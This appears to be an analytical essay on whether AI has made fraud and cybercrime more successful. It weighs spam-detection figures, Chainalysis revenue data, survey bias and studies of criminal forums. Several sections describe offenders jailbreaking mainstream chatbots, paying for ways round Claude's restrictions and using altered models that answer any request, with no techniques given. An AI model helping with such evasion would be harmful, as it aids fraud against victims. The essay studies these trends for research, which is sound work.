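A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them, but those rates may change. Tests on old email give the wrong false-alarm rate for new email if human writing has since become more like a chatbot's, or if more people now correct their English with grammar software. The number of AI emails a detector misses is even harder to know, because offenders may use models the researchers never tested. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) called detecting text from unknown models a largely unsolved problem. Missed AI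 emails would make the 51% estimate too low, and a rise in false alarms would make it too high.

The choice of emails also affects the result. The Barracuda collection contains messages that the company's own systems caught, so it will include too few AI emails if AI helps them get past filters, or too many if the filters recognise a chatbot's style. Most of the recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so offenders who write poor English had a particular reason to use a chatbot.

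These differences make much higher figures hard to interpret. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, repeats KnowBe4's figure of 82% for phishing emails. KnowBe4 sells security training and has different customers from Barracuda, which did not report phishing as a category. Even within Barracuda's collection, the share was 14% for one kind of email and 51% for another, so the gap between 51% and 82% across different collections is no evidence that either company is wrong or that AI use has grown.

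The share of emails written with AI is also a poor measure of how many criminals use it. If nine spammers each send 10,000 emails written without AI and one more sends 90,000 written with it, AI has written half of the emails but only one spammer in ten uses it. This is a realistic concern, because the researchers found offenders using AI to produce many versions of the same message.

The researchers also found little change in the purpose of the emails. AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but they conveyed no more urgency than human ones. Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author as saying that attackers mainly used AI to improve their writing, not to change their strategies. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors, went further and said AI-generated spam was nothing to worry about as long as it remained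 text. That judgement depends on how well the messages work, which the study didn't measure. The 51% figure, like INTERPOL's 55%, measures the use of AI, not whether it makes criminals more capable.

### Scams that pay for AI

In January 2026 the head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, gave evidence to the US Senate's Committee on Aging. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) compared scams whose crypto wallets had visible links to Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software, with scams that had no such links.

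| Measure | Link to AI seller | No link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2m | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven concluded that AI was helping scammers manage more victims at once and making the larger scams more persuasive. Two news articles went further. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* reported 4.5 times the revenue as 4.5 times the profit, although the testimony gives no costs. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interpreted the figures as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them".

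But these were different operations, and those that bought AI may have been larger to begin with. A big scam has more money to spend on tools and more staff to use them. It may also last longer, which gives it more time to earn money and to make a purchase that Chainalysis can see.

This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the size of the operation, affects both whether a scam buys AI and how much it earns. It can produce a gap like Chainalysis's even if AI is useless. In a hypothetical market, 100 large scams earn $4 million each and 900 small ones earn $400,000 each, whatever software they use. Sixty of the large scams and 45 of the small ones buy AI.

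| | Large scams | Small scams | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought AI | 60 | 45 | $2.46m |
| Did not buy AI | 40 | 855 | $0.56m |

The scams with AI earn 4.4 times as much on average, yet no scammer has gained a dollar from it.

The testimony contains a strong hint that something like this is happening. Scams that used phishing kits (ready-made packages for building fake websites) were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A kit that anyone can buy is unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 688. More likely, organised operations buy kits, accounts and AI together, while many of the "regular" scams are tiny. Treating the 4.5 figure as the effect of AI would, by the same reasoning, mean treating the 688 as the effect of phishing kits.

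The comparison could also understate AI's effect. Burns Koven acknowledged that many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, where Chainalysis can't see the purchase, so the group without a link includes an unknown number of scams that use AI. If AI does raise revenue, those scams narrow the gap between the groups. Confounding by size still looks like the bigger problem.

Scams with a link to an AI seller seem to have earned more per day because they received more payments, rather than larger ones. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for these scams and $133 for those without such a link, though this is a rough estimate because it divides a median by an average. AI may have helped the scams bring in more payments, or the scams linked to AI sellers may simply have been larger operations.

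### A few answers multiplied by millions

Surveys can give wrong estimates even when researchers ask about the right crime. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how a handful of people can determine an estimate of national losses. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 of a country's 200 million adults. Each respondent represents 200,000 adults, so every dollar a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the national estimate.

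If 20 of the 1,000 respondents are victims and each lost $500, the estimate is $2 billion. If one of them instead reports a loss of $50,000, the estimate rises to $11.9 billion, and that one person accounts for 84% of it. If that person had really lost $5,000 and the interviewer typed an extra zero, the correct estimate would have been $2.9 billion.

Errors in survey answers about losses don't cancel out, because nobody can report losing less than nothing, but there is no limit to how much a person can exaggerate. In 2006 the FTC discarded two answers from an identity theft survey of about 5,000 people, including a claim to have lost $999,999 in stolen intellectual property. Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion to the $15.6 billion estimate of total losses.

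Survey estimates are even less reliable for rare crimes because few respondents are victims. If 1% of people are victims of a crime and another 1% invent a loss, half of the reported cases are false. Estimates of AI fraud are especially vulnerable to such errors because they depend on a fraction of an already small group. If 12% of the 20 victims in the example mention AI, the estimated national cost of AI fraud depends on the answers of two or three people.

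Florêncio and Herley suggest dividing the mean loss by the median to see how much a few large losses dominate. For household wealth in the United States the ratio is about 4, and they argue that anything higher requires impractically large samples. In Gallup's 2026 survey the ratio was about 11. Gallup published the mean, the median and a wide confidence interval, so readers can see the uncertainty, but the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for false answers.

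False survey answers distort percentages less than they distort totals. One untruthful respondent in 1,000 can shift the share of people who say they encountered an AI scam by only a tenth of a percentage point. The accuracy of that share also depends on whether respondents could tell that a scam used AI.

### What security companies can see

Florêncio and Herley quote an earlier complaint by Anderson and colleagues that security vendors and police forces have a vested interest in under- or over-reporting. For example, Barracuda ends its account of AI-written spam by calling AI-based email security "crucial". Burns Koven of Chainalysis urged Congress to have regulators encourage fraud-prevention technologies "such as Chainalysis Alterya", the company's own AI product. Beaumont complained that the ransomware paper failed to disclose that MIT academics sat on the advisory board of Safe Security,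 which also sells an AI product.

These companies are still worth listening to, because they see attacks that police and academics do not. An email filter records failed attempts, which British banks' figures for authorised push payment fraud leave out. The public ledger of cryptocurrency payments includes transfers from victims who never told anyone. Chainalysis can often start from one known payment and find hundreds of others to the same scam. By the time of the testimony, it had traced at least $14 billion in scam payments worldwide for 2025, and it expected the total to pass $17 billion as it identified more wallets.

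Outsiders can also check some of Chainalysis's work. Governments use its tracing to freeze and seize money, with an estimated $34 billion secured so far, and investigators can discover when it has led them to the wrong wallet. Nobody has a similar way to check the claim that AI made a scam 4.5 times as lucrative, so the company could be very good at finding scams and still be wrong about why some of them earn more.

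Commercial interest is also an unreliable guide to which numbers are wrong. Barracuda would probably have sold more software by announcing that AI wrote most business email compromise messages, but it published a figure of 14%. It also gave academics data they could not have collected themselves. The ransomware paper had academic authors too, and MIT's name probably helped its 80% figure spread.

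## How do offenders use AI, judging by their own forums?

Many offenders use online forums to trade tools, ask for help and complain about what failed. Their posts can reveal uses of AI that victims never notice. Hughes and colleagues searched for such uses in CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre that covers more than 15 years of posts. Some of its forums cover hacking in general, and others specialise in stolen accounts, video game cheats, romance scams or tricks for climbing Google's rankings. Anyone can join these forums, so the archive covers beginners and small-time operators better than professional gangs.

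Hughes and colleagues compared their findings with two imagined futures. In the more extreme one, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex after a science fiction series, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal gang. One person could then run a largely automated "gang in a box" instead of renting each tool and service from a different supplier. In the milder one, "vibercrime", offenders use AI for coding and routine administration. The name comes from vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Vibercrime would bring in more beginners and let each programmer run more projects, but the trade in criminal services would stay organised as it is now.

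### From 100 million posts to 3,203 threads

The researchers first searched the archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", which produced 808,526 threads. They then dropped threads that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, which left 97,895. Not all of these threads were about AI, because "model" has many meanings and one matching post was enough to include a whole thread.

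The researchers used software to group threads with similar content into 122 topics, then picked out 11 that concerned AI, such as voice cloning, coding assistants and the automatic writing of articles. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in any month. These counts understate the interest in AI because the software didn't assign many of the threads to any topic, including 43.7% of those on six boards devoted to AI.

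Two researchers then sorted 3,203 threads into themes by hand. They had chosen 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. A language model had flagged the other 2,603 as being about vibe coding or hacking with AI. About a fifth of those were irrelevant, and the model's finer labels, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, were almost always wrong. The model's selection alone would also have been misleading, because it was full of talk about coding, and other uses were far more common in the random threads.

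The language model chose 81% of the threads that the researchers read by hand, so simply counting themes would have exaggerated the importance of coding. The main findings are therefore the researchers' judgements about what was typical, without percentages. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions to get a better feel for the forums.

### Chatbots made for criminals

From 2023, forum members advertised chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, which supposedly had no safeguards and had been trained on criminal material. The press and security companies gave them a great deal of attention. On the forums, Hughes and colleagues found mostly requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. They found no significant evidence that anyone had used these products successfully, either to learn or to build working tools. People who claimed to have developed one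 famous product wrote that it was just "an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) found similar doubts among more serious offenders. The paper covers 163 threads posted on 21 forums between January and July 2025. Some of these forums, including Exploit and XSS, admit only people existing members have invited or vetted. The threads mentioned 27 criminal AI products, 21 of them only once or twice. Forum members suspected that many were scams or resold versions of ChatGPT, and one warned that a seller could build in a back door and take whatever the buyer stole. Mainstream products were more popular. Of the 61 threads that discussed legal AI tools, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, while WormGPT, the best-known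 criminal brand, came up in 13 threads.

Security companies now give much the same account, although they stand to gain from alarm. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), the original WormGPT closed in August 2023, and the products now using its name share none of its code. Most criminal chatbots are new interfaces to existing models, and many are short-lived or fraudulent. ReliaQuest, another security company, reports that offenders have moved from branded criminal chatbots to manipulating mainstream models and using downloadable ones.

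Rapid7 nevertheless argues, on thin evidence, that criminal AI lowers the skill needed for crime. It says that one free chatbot, KawaiiGPT, shows little sign of doing more than basic text generation, yet concludes that the product lowers the barrier to taking part in crime. That may be true if a beginner feels encouraged to try a scam, but Rapid7 gives no examples of beginners who succeeded. News of another criminal chatbot is very weak evidence of uplift, especially if the buyers could have used ChatGPT.

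### Help for people who can already code

Mainstream chatbots did help some forum members with programming. One member spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading email, then ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of the success stories that Hughes and colleagues read were like this, and most came from people's legal jobs or hobbies. AI was replacing web searches, cheat sheets and code copied from other programmers. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum member using it to discover a new software flaw or to make malware harder to detect.

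Forum members said that users need to know enough to ask for the right thing and to find what broke. In one thread, someone explained how to use DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to disguise malware from Windows' built-in defences. Another member replied that a security analyst could do a day's work in an hour if the malware was made this way. It was also easier for beginners to buy or download scripts that already worked.

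This testimony may be biased, because experienced programmers, whose opinions carry weight on a forum, have reasons to play down a tool that might replace them. One malware writer quoted by Dupont and colleagues argued that AI produces poor malware, then added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". Hughes and colleagues also interpret the insistence on skill partly as a defence of the traditional hacker's status. But beginners also complained that they couldn't get the tools to produce anything useful, which is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

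If the forum members are right, AI has added few offenders who can code, but it saves existing ones time that they could spend on more attempts.

### Cheap content in crowded markets

The clearest gains were in schemes that offenders had automated before chatbots existed. One is to fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from advertising. A forum member suggested copying a list of local doctors and having a language model turn each entry into sentences, to produce hundreds of pages that Google was less likely to mark as worthless. Others sold e-books written mostly by ChatGPT. Schemes like these often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took hours of copying, editing and making the text sound human.

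These markets soon became saturated, so additional content earned less and less. From 2024 onwards, forum members complained that their websites were losing visitors because people asked chatbots instead of searching, or read Google's AI summaries without clicking through. Many responded by using AI to publish even more pages, each of which earned less than before. In such a market, AI can give each user an advantage over rivals who don't have it without increasing what the group earns overall.

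Something similar happened in romance scams and in "eWhoring", where someone uses another person's sexual images to get money from people who think they are talking to that person. AI let offenders write to more people and produce pictures or voice messages on request. One offender claimed to answer messages with a cloned voice and, in special cases, to hold live video calls using a fake face. But forum members believed that potential victims had become more suspicious and that some now preferred AI companions. One adviser recommended charging more for conversation with a real woman and advertising that she was real.

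Threads from the vetted forums suggest that more professional fraudsters had more ambitious plans. Dupont and colleagues found people discussing chatbots that would help an offender rehearse a deception, and assistants that would suggest arguments to scam call-centre staff during calls with victims. A seller on Exploit advertised software that would phone victims in several languages and ask for the one-time codes that protect their bank accounts. On the open forums in CrimeBB, by contrast, Hughes and colleagues found mostly speculation about using voice and video in such fraud. The difference could mean that professionals were ahead, but an advertisement doesn't prove that the software worked or that anyone bought it.

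### Do safeguards hold back ordinary offenders?

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards have made large-scale misuse harder, which they admit is surprising for a paper so critical of the AI industry. In 2023, forum members found it easy to jailbreak the main chatbots. From late 2024, they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to models they could download and run themselves, where a jailbreak keeps working because the company can't update the downloaded copy. They found these models slower and much less capable.

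The threads Dupont and colleagues studied also suggest that forum members found safeguards a nuisance. Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the material they coded, compared with 8.8% for general advice on using commercial models for crime. Forum members thought Claude was particularly resistant to misuse and DeepSeek less so, and one person on the Exploit forum offered to pay for a way round Claude's restrictions.

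Prices might be a better test of safeguards than complaints. In 2023 a seller on one of the forums in CrimeBB charged about a dollar for each fake nude image of a real person. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a business can exist only if customers find the images hard to make themselves, and that researchers could track the price to see whether safeguards were working. If demand stayed the same, a rising price would suggest that the images had become harder to make.

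One reason to doubt that safeguards offer much lasting protection is the supply of models without them. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied downloadable models that people had altered to answer any request, and described their scale and use as alarming. They also found criminals sharing scripts for building cheap alternatives to the chatbots sold to criminals. In 2024 and 2025, the poor quality of downloadable models held some forum members back, but that will change if the models become good enough for the job.

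Offenders also often don't need to ask for anything forbidden. The coding help that forum members valued most was for ordinary tasks, such as sorting email or building a website, which a chatbot has no reason to refuse. Safeguards can therefore make it harder to get malware or abusive images from a mainstream model and still not affect the uses that offenders find most helpful. We can't tell from the forums how many crimes safeguards prevented, because there is no comparable group of offenders who had the same models without them.

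### Wider use in 2026

Dupont and colleagues judged that offenders were still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. The first version of Hughes and colleagues' study, released in March 2026, reported similar findings from data up to December 2025. The University of Edinburgh's news article *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* summed up the advice to industry as "don't panic yet". According to the article, the more immediate danger came from companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little skill.

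The headline no longer fits the evidence, because a later version of the study, with data up to 10 July 2026, describes mass adoption of Claude for vibe coding from January onwards, at about the same time as in the legitimate software industry. The number of threads matching the search grew from 97,895 to 175,290. More than four times as many new threads were added per month as before, though changes in what the archive collected could explain part of the increase. The researchers read 575 threads from this larger set.

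They found that offenders still used AI mainly for ordinary programming, and that experienced people still benefited most while beginners continued to struggle. More people now complained about AI-written projects that had become too messy to maintain. A typical member would announce a finished program and then complain that nobody would pay for it. Prices for software work were falling, and some fraudsters mentioned doing low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income.

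Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding help as a new baseline, with no gold rush for those who use it. This is a claim about profit, and there can be uplift without higher profits. If every programmer on a forum works twice as fast, competition may push prices down until none of them earns more than before, but their customers still get more software for the same money. Those customers may then be more capable than they would be without AI.

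Sophos' *AI in the underground* provides some evidence that AI skills remained scarce. Since January 2026, the security company has noticed more offers to hire or work with AI specialists, including from people who already recruit programmers and fraudsters. Someone who offers to pay for expertise probably lacks it, so these posts support the view that using the tools takes skill. The willingness to pay also suggests that some offenders expect to make money from AI.

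The products Sophos describes are weaker evidence. They include voice bots for phone fraud and a marketplace that supposedly uses machine learning to sort stolen company data. Another seller connected an established hacking tool to Claude, which Sophos thinks mainly made the tool more convenient. Sophos didn't check whether any of these products worked as advertised. It also says that only a limited number of offenders use generative AI for deception.

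These uses are closer to vibercrime than to the Stand-Alone Complex. Even in 2026, the forum members who discussed agents mostly used them for dull administrative work and running social media bots. Hughes and colleagues see only "glimmers" of the more extreme future, mainly in the contest between bot operators and the platforms that try to detect them.

### Where in a fraud do offenders mention AI?

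In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which stages of fraud AI had reached. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a forum accessed through the anonymity network Tor. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, then searched for 32 AI-related terms.

| Stage | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share mentioning AI |
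|---|---|---|---|
| Technical tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction of the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
| Total | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

Mentions of AI rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards. Most were about general models, and searches for the names of five criminal chatbots, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, found only 109 matches. The execution and extraction stages of fraud together accounted for only 8 of the 1,102 mentions. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI has had little effect on the operational end of fraud.

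Much of the contrast between 8 and 1,102 mentions comes from the small size of those two communities, which produced only 4.7% of the posts and comments. If people had mentioned AI equally often everywhere, the two communities would have had about 52 mentions. The hacking community, which makes up the whole of the technical tools stage, inflates that figure because it talks about AI far more than any other. The two communities would have had 24 mentions at the average rate outside the hacking community, or 17 at the rate in the stolen-data communities.

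Fraudsters in the last two stages seem to mention AI less than others, perhaps by a half to two-thirds. The gap is much smaller than the raw count suggests, and there are so few mentions that one busy thread could change it noticeably. General reticence doesn't explain the gap well, at least for money laundering. Posts in that community typically drew four comments, more than at any other stage, so its members were willing to discuss their problems at length.

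Forum members who discussed false identities mentioned AI slightly more often than those who discussed fraud techniques, and about twice as often as those who discussed stolen data, yet Sundriyal and colleagues group the false-identities stage with those that show negligible AI activity. Rapid7 reports a trade in fake faces and altered documents for getting past the identity checks that banks and other platforms run on new customers. If these services work, AI may be helping offenders open accounts to receive stolen money, even though hardly anyone in the laundering community mentions it.

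The study also shows only where on Dread people talk about AI, which is a rough guide to the stage of a crime at which they use it. Someone who uses ChatGPT to talk a bank employee into releasing a payment might describe it in the general fraud community, where it would count as a technique. People naturally go to a hacking community to discuss new software, whatever they intend to use it for.

### What silence on a forum means

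The forum studies depend on what offenders choose to write. A fraudster who has found a profitable use for AI has good reason to keep quiet, since publicity attracts competitors and the police. Suppose 1,000 offenders try AI and it helps 400 of them. If 20% of the other 600 complain on a forum but only 2% of the 400 mention their success, a researcher will find 120 complaints and 8 success stories, which would make AI look almost useless.

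Hughes and colleagues reply that when a method works, someone usually tries to make money by selling guides, tools or services based on it, and sellers have to advertise. They found people selling jailbreaks, AI accounts and fake images, but hardly any AI services for running botnets (networks of hijacked computers) or laundering money. They argue that if AI had transformed those activities, there would be signs of it in the market.

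This is a good argument against a large hidden change that depends on specialist products, but it is weaker when ordinary commercial products are enough. Forum users who asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces were told to use the agents that legal companies already sold. No criminal market formed because a suitable tool was easy to get.

A fall in discussion is hard to interpret for the same reason. Talk about criminal chatbots declined after early 2024, and the researchers took this as a sign that the products had disappointed people. Talk about using AI to write articles also declined, but they suspect this was because the methods worked so well that people no longer needed to discuss them. Their reading of the threads supports both interpretations, but they could not have distinguished failure from success using the counts alone.

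Keyword searches also miss AI use that people don't mention. Someone who writes "I fixed the script last night" may have used Claude without thinking it worth saying. Comment counts on Dread give a hint of this. In its stolen-data communities, where AI is a rare subject, posts about it typically received eight comments after ChatGPT's release, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, posts about AI got no more attention than other posts. As AI becomes routine, people have less reason to name it, so keyword searches will miss a growing share of its use.

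Dupont and colleagues warn that some people on the forums are police and security analysts using false identities, who have to post regularly to be believed. Forum members also complain about chatbot-written posts, often from people trying to look knowledgeable. Both kinds of post could increase the talk about AI without any change in crime.

The most serious gap in the forum studies is the people they leave out. CrimeBB excludes invitation-only groups, large criminal organisations and people who communicate only in private, and Hughes and colleagues did not set out to study states. Dupont and colleagues reached some vetted forums, but even there members may save their best methods for people they trust. Governments and well-funded gangs can hire specialists to adapt AI to their needs, and investigators have documented some intrusions in which they did. The forum studies could therefore be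 right about the typical small-time offender and still miss a change among the few groups able to do the most damage.

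## Why do new tools often fail to make offenders more successful?

Most of the help forum members described, such as faster coding and cheaper text, comes early in a crime. Criminologists have a standard way of describing the whole offence, which Derek Cornish proposed in the 1990s. They treat it as a script, a sequence of stages from preparation to getting away with the proceeds. A burglar's script might include choosing a house, getting in, finding valuables, leaving and selling the goods. A better lock pick helps the burglar get in, but is of little benefit if he can't find a buyer.

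Different people can carry out different stages, so a script also shows where offenders depend on one another. Sundriyal and colleagues sorted the fraud communities on Dread into six stages and found that 71.6% of the 50,761 accounts had posted about only one. This probably overstates specialisation, because most accounts posted very little. Most accounts in the community that discusses attacking banks never posted about laundering, but 12.5% did, compared with 6.9% of all accounts, so the two groups do mix. Sundriyal and colleagues concluded that they overlap less than chance would predict. This looks like a mistake, because their estimate of chance doesn't seem to account for the size of each community. It predicts almost the same overlap with the laundering community for the hacking community (15,025 users) as for the bank community (2,065 users).

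### How a criminal business grows

While a script describes a single offence, the framework of Anderson and colleagues describes how a whole type of cybercrime grows or fails to grow. Such a crime needs certain preconditions, and newcomers must overcome barriers to entry. They then look for pathways to scale, run into bottlenecks and benefit if defenders are weak or absent. Eventually the crime reaches saturation, when competition or a shortage of victims stops further growth.

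The table applies the six stages to an ordinary fraud, a fake online shop that takes payment for trainers and never sends them.

| Stage | The fake shop | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | People pay unfamiliar shops before the goods arrive | Little, because they already do |
| Barriers to entry | The fraudster needs a website, photos and sales text | Some help, though templates and copied photos also work |
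| Pathways to scale | The fraudster opens more shops in more languages | A lot, through cheap translation and automatic replies to customers |
| Bottlenecks | Banks close the accounts that receive the money | Perhaps fake documents for opening new ones |
| Weak defenders | Platforms are slow to remove the adverts | Text that varies from shop to shop |
| Saturation | Shoppers grow wary and rival fraudsters buy the same adverts | Nothing, and more fake shops make it worse |

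AI could significantly help offenders evade defenders. Hughes and colleagues explain that defenders catch mass-produced scams largely by looking for repeated patterns, which are harder to find when software words every copy differently. But a fraudster who uses AI to open ten shops instead of one still needs somewhere to put the money.

The framework also helps explain why offenders can be slow to use a new technology well. In a summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson and colleagues compare cybercrime to a tech start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang can't raise venture capital, so it has to pay for experiments out of its profits. Hughes and colleagues add that criminals rarely invent technology and are much better at adapting what legitimate companies have developed. Lack of capital is a smaller obstacle to using a chatbot, which costs little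 or nothing, than to building a specialised system around one.

A weakness of the framework is that someone could use it to explain almost any result afterwards. They could say that AI had no effect on a crime because a bottleneck remained, or that it had a large effect because it removed one. To test the framework, researchers would have to name the bottleneck in advance and measure whether AI changes it.

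### Skill that offenders can already rent

Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that people report almost every cybercrime as a sophisticated attack, even when it is ordinary, because they have incentives to do so. For example, a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the intruder was brilliant. Anyone who believes these descriptions will expect that a tool supplying technical skill would transform crime.

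Most offenders stopped needing much skill long ago. According to Hughes and colleagues, a small number of fairly skilled people committed most cybercrime in the 1980s and early 1990s, often with tools they had built. Larger communities then formed in which beginners used other people's tools without understanding them. The tools were hard to set up, so a trade in customer support grew, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to rent out the tool and the labour together. Some of the work became so simple that low-paid staff with almost no technical skill could do it. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes an illicit economy that has become industrialised around shared infrastructure.

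*Plug and Prey?*, which used six years of data from eight anonymous online markets, points out that outsourcing of this kind lowers the barriers for aspiring criminals. Outsourcing also raises the baseline for judging AI. Suppose a beginner can set up a working phishing page 5% of the time without help, 90% of the time with a rented kit and 92% of the time with AI. A trial that compared AI with no help would find that AI raised the success rate about eighteenfold, but for a beginner who can rent the kit, AI adds only two percentage points.

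But renting has drawbacks that AI may avoid. Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, asks how an industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and protectors could have grown so large when its members distrust one another so intensely. A fraudster can't sue a supplier who takes the money and disappears. The company behind a mainstream chatbot is unlikely to cheat its users, so the chatbot could be worth having even if it works no better than a rented kit.

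The rented services also leave offenders with a lot of work. Hughes and colleagues identify dull administration, cashing out and dealing with customers as a major barrier to growth for many cybercrime businesses. Legitimate companies are trying to hand these tasks over to AI. Cheap criminal services are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI gives beginners much new technical ability, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can replace a gang's office staff.

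### Getting the money out

One argument that money mules were a bottleneck is that thieves had many passwords but few ways to use them. In an example from Florêncio and Herley, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule loses $8,100, and the mule's account is no longer useful to the thief. Brian Krebs, a journalist who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled only one transfer.

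Passwords were far easier to collect. Researchers who examined the Torpig botnet found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, thieves would have needed about that many new mules each year to use the passwords from that botnet alone. Cisco, a network equipment company, estimated in 2010 that stolen passwords could outnumber the available mules by as much as 10,000 to 1.

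Sellers typically advertised stolen accounts for 5% or less of the money in them, which also suggests that emptying an account was the hard and valuable part. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Florêncio and Herley warn, nobody had published an observation of a completed sale, and some of the sellers were probably trying to cheat their customers.

A thief who tries to avoid the problem by taking amounts too small for anyone to notice looks less likely to succeed than one who makes large transfers. To steal $10,000 in transfers of $10, the thief needs 1,000 of them to go unnoticed. If *p* is the chance that someone notices any one transfer, the chance that all 1,000 go unnoticed is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which exceeds 50% only if *p* is below 0.07%.

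AI might relieve the shortage of mules, because thieves recruit them through persuasion, usually by offering them a job working from home. A chatbot could write the job adverts, interview the applicants and hurry them into making the transfer. Florêncio and Herley wrote in 2011, so they could not have tested whether this would work.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and placed more than 100 orders for the drugs, fake luxury goods and software it advertised. Only 13 banks handled the card payments for these orders. Three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam, assuming that each sales network used the same banks throughout.

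Spammers could easily replace other parts of the business. A new web address cost less than a dollar in bulk, and hosting that resisted complaints started at about $30 a month. Setting up with a new bank involved checks and fees, and the researchers found no payment company willing to provide an account in less than five days. They kept placing orders for four months after the study and found only one bank they had not seen before.

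Spammers' dependence on three banks shows where pressure would hurt them most, but it doesn't show that payment limited their income. A business that depends on three banks can still grow if those banks will process as many payments as it sends them. Criminals ran out of mules, but nothing in the study suggests that the banks had reached a limit. More persuasive spam could therefore have brought in more money in 2010, until someone persuaded the banks to stop.

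### More offenders, the same victims

A tool can work well and still leave its users no better off. Florêncio and Herley compare password theft to a common resource that anyone can exploit. New thieves keep arriving as long as they can earn more from it than they could elsewhere, and they quickly copy whatever works. Banks and browser makers respond to the rise in theft with better defences, so more thieves share less money.

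Suppose 100 thieves share $10 million a year, or $100,000 each. A new tool attracts another 100 thieves, and the banks' response cuts the total to $8 million. Each thief now makes $40,000, even though all of them have a better tool.

Victims' total losses can rise even when each offender earns less. If the 200 thieves had instead taken $15 million, each would have earned $75,000, which is still less than before, but the victims would have lost 50% more. Offenders' complaints on forums about poor returns therefore don't show whether victims' losses have risen.

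Competition limits the harm from some crimes more than others. Websites compete for a fixed number of places at the top of the search results, but the number of people who might fall for a romance scam seems less fixed, given the steady rise in British cases.

### What instructions leave out

People could read instructions for many crimes online long before they could ask a chatbot. The political scientist Michael Kenney studied would-be terrorists' use of such material and argued that it conveyed abstract technical knowledge much better than practical skill, which people acquire through practice and often from someone more experienced. A chatbot improves on a manual because it can answer questions, but a beginner still has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it.

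Learning a criminal trade also has a social side. Hughes and colleagues think people exaggerate the role of criminal chatbots as hacking teachers, because newcomers value the friends and sense of identity they get from a forum as much as the knowledge. In the communities of the 1990s, beginners were something like apprentices, who started with other people's tools and picked up skills over time. Even with perfect instructions, a newcomer to the distrustful industry Lusthaus describes still has to find partners who won't cheat them or inform on them.

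This argument is more convincing for hackers who want status among other hackers than for fraudsters who only want money. It also depends on a person doing the work. If an agent can carry out the technical steps itself, as one did in the hacking challenges of April 2026, its user has less to learn. The user would still need trustworthy partners for anything the agent couldn't do, which may include receiving the money.

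### Why an absurd email can be profitable

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gave a reason why better writing might not help a fraudster. It examined emails that offer a share of a hidden fortune in return for help or a fee. On a website that collects these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. Many people associate Nigeria with this scam, so a fraudster who wanted as many replies as possible would name almost anywhere else.

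Herley argues that the fraudster wants replies only from people who are likely to pay. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, and that time is wasted if the person becomes suspicious after two weeks. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later, so the few people who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

The underlying calculation is simple. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

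*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people would pay, a fraudster can profit from targeting everyone only if a success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. Otherwise the fraudster has to be selective, and any filter that screens out people who wouldn't pay will also screen out some who would.

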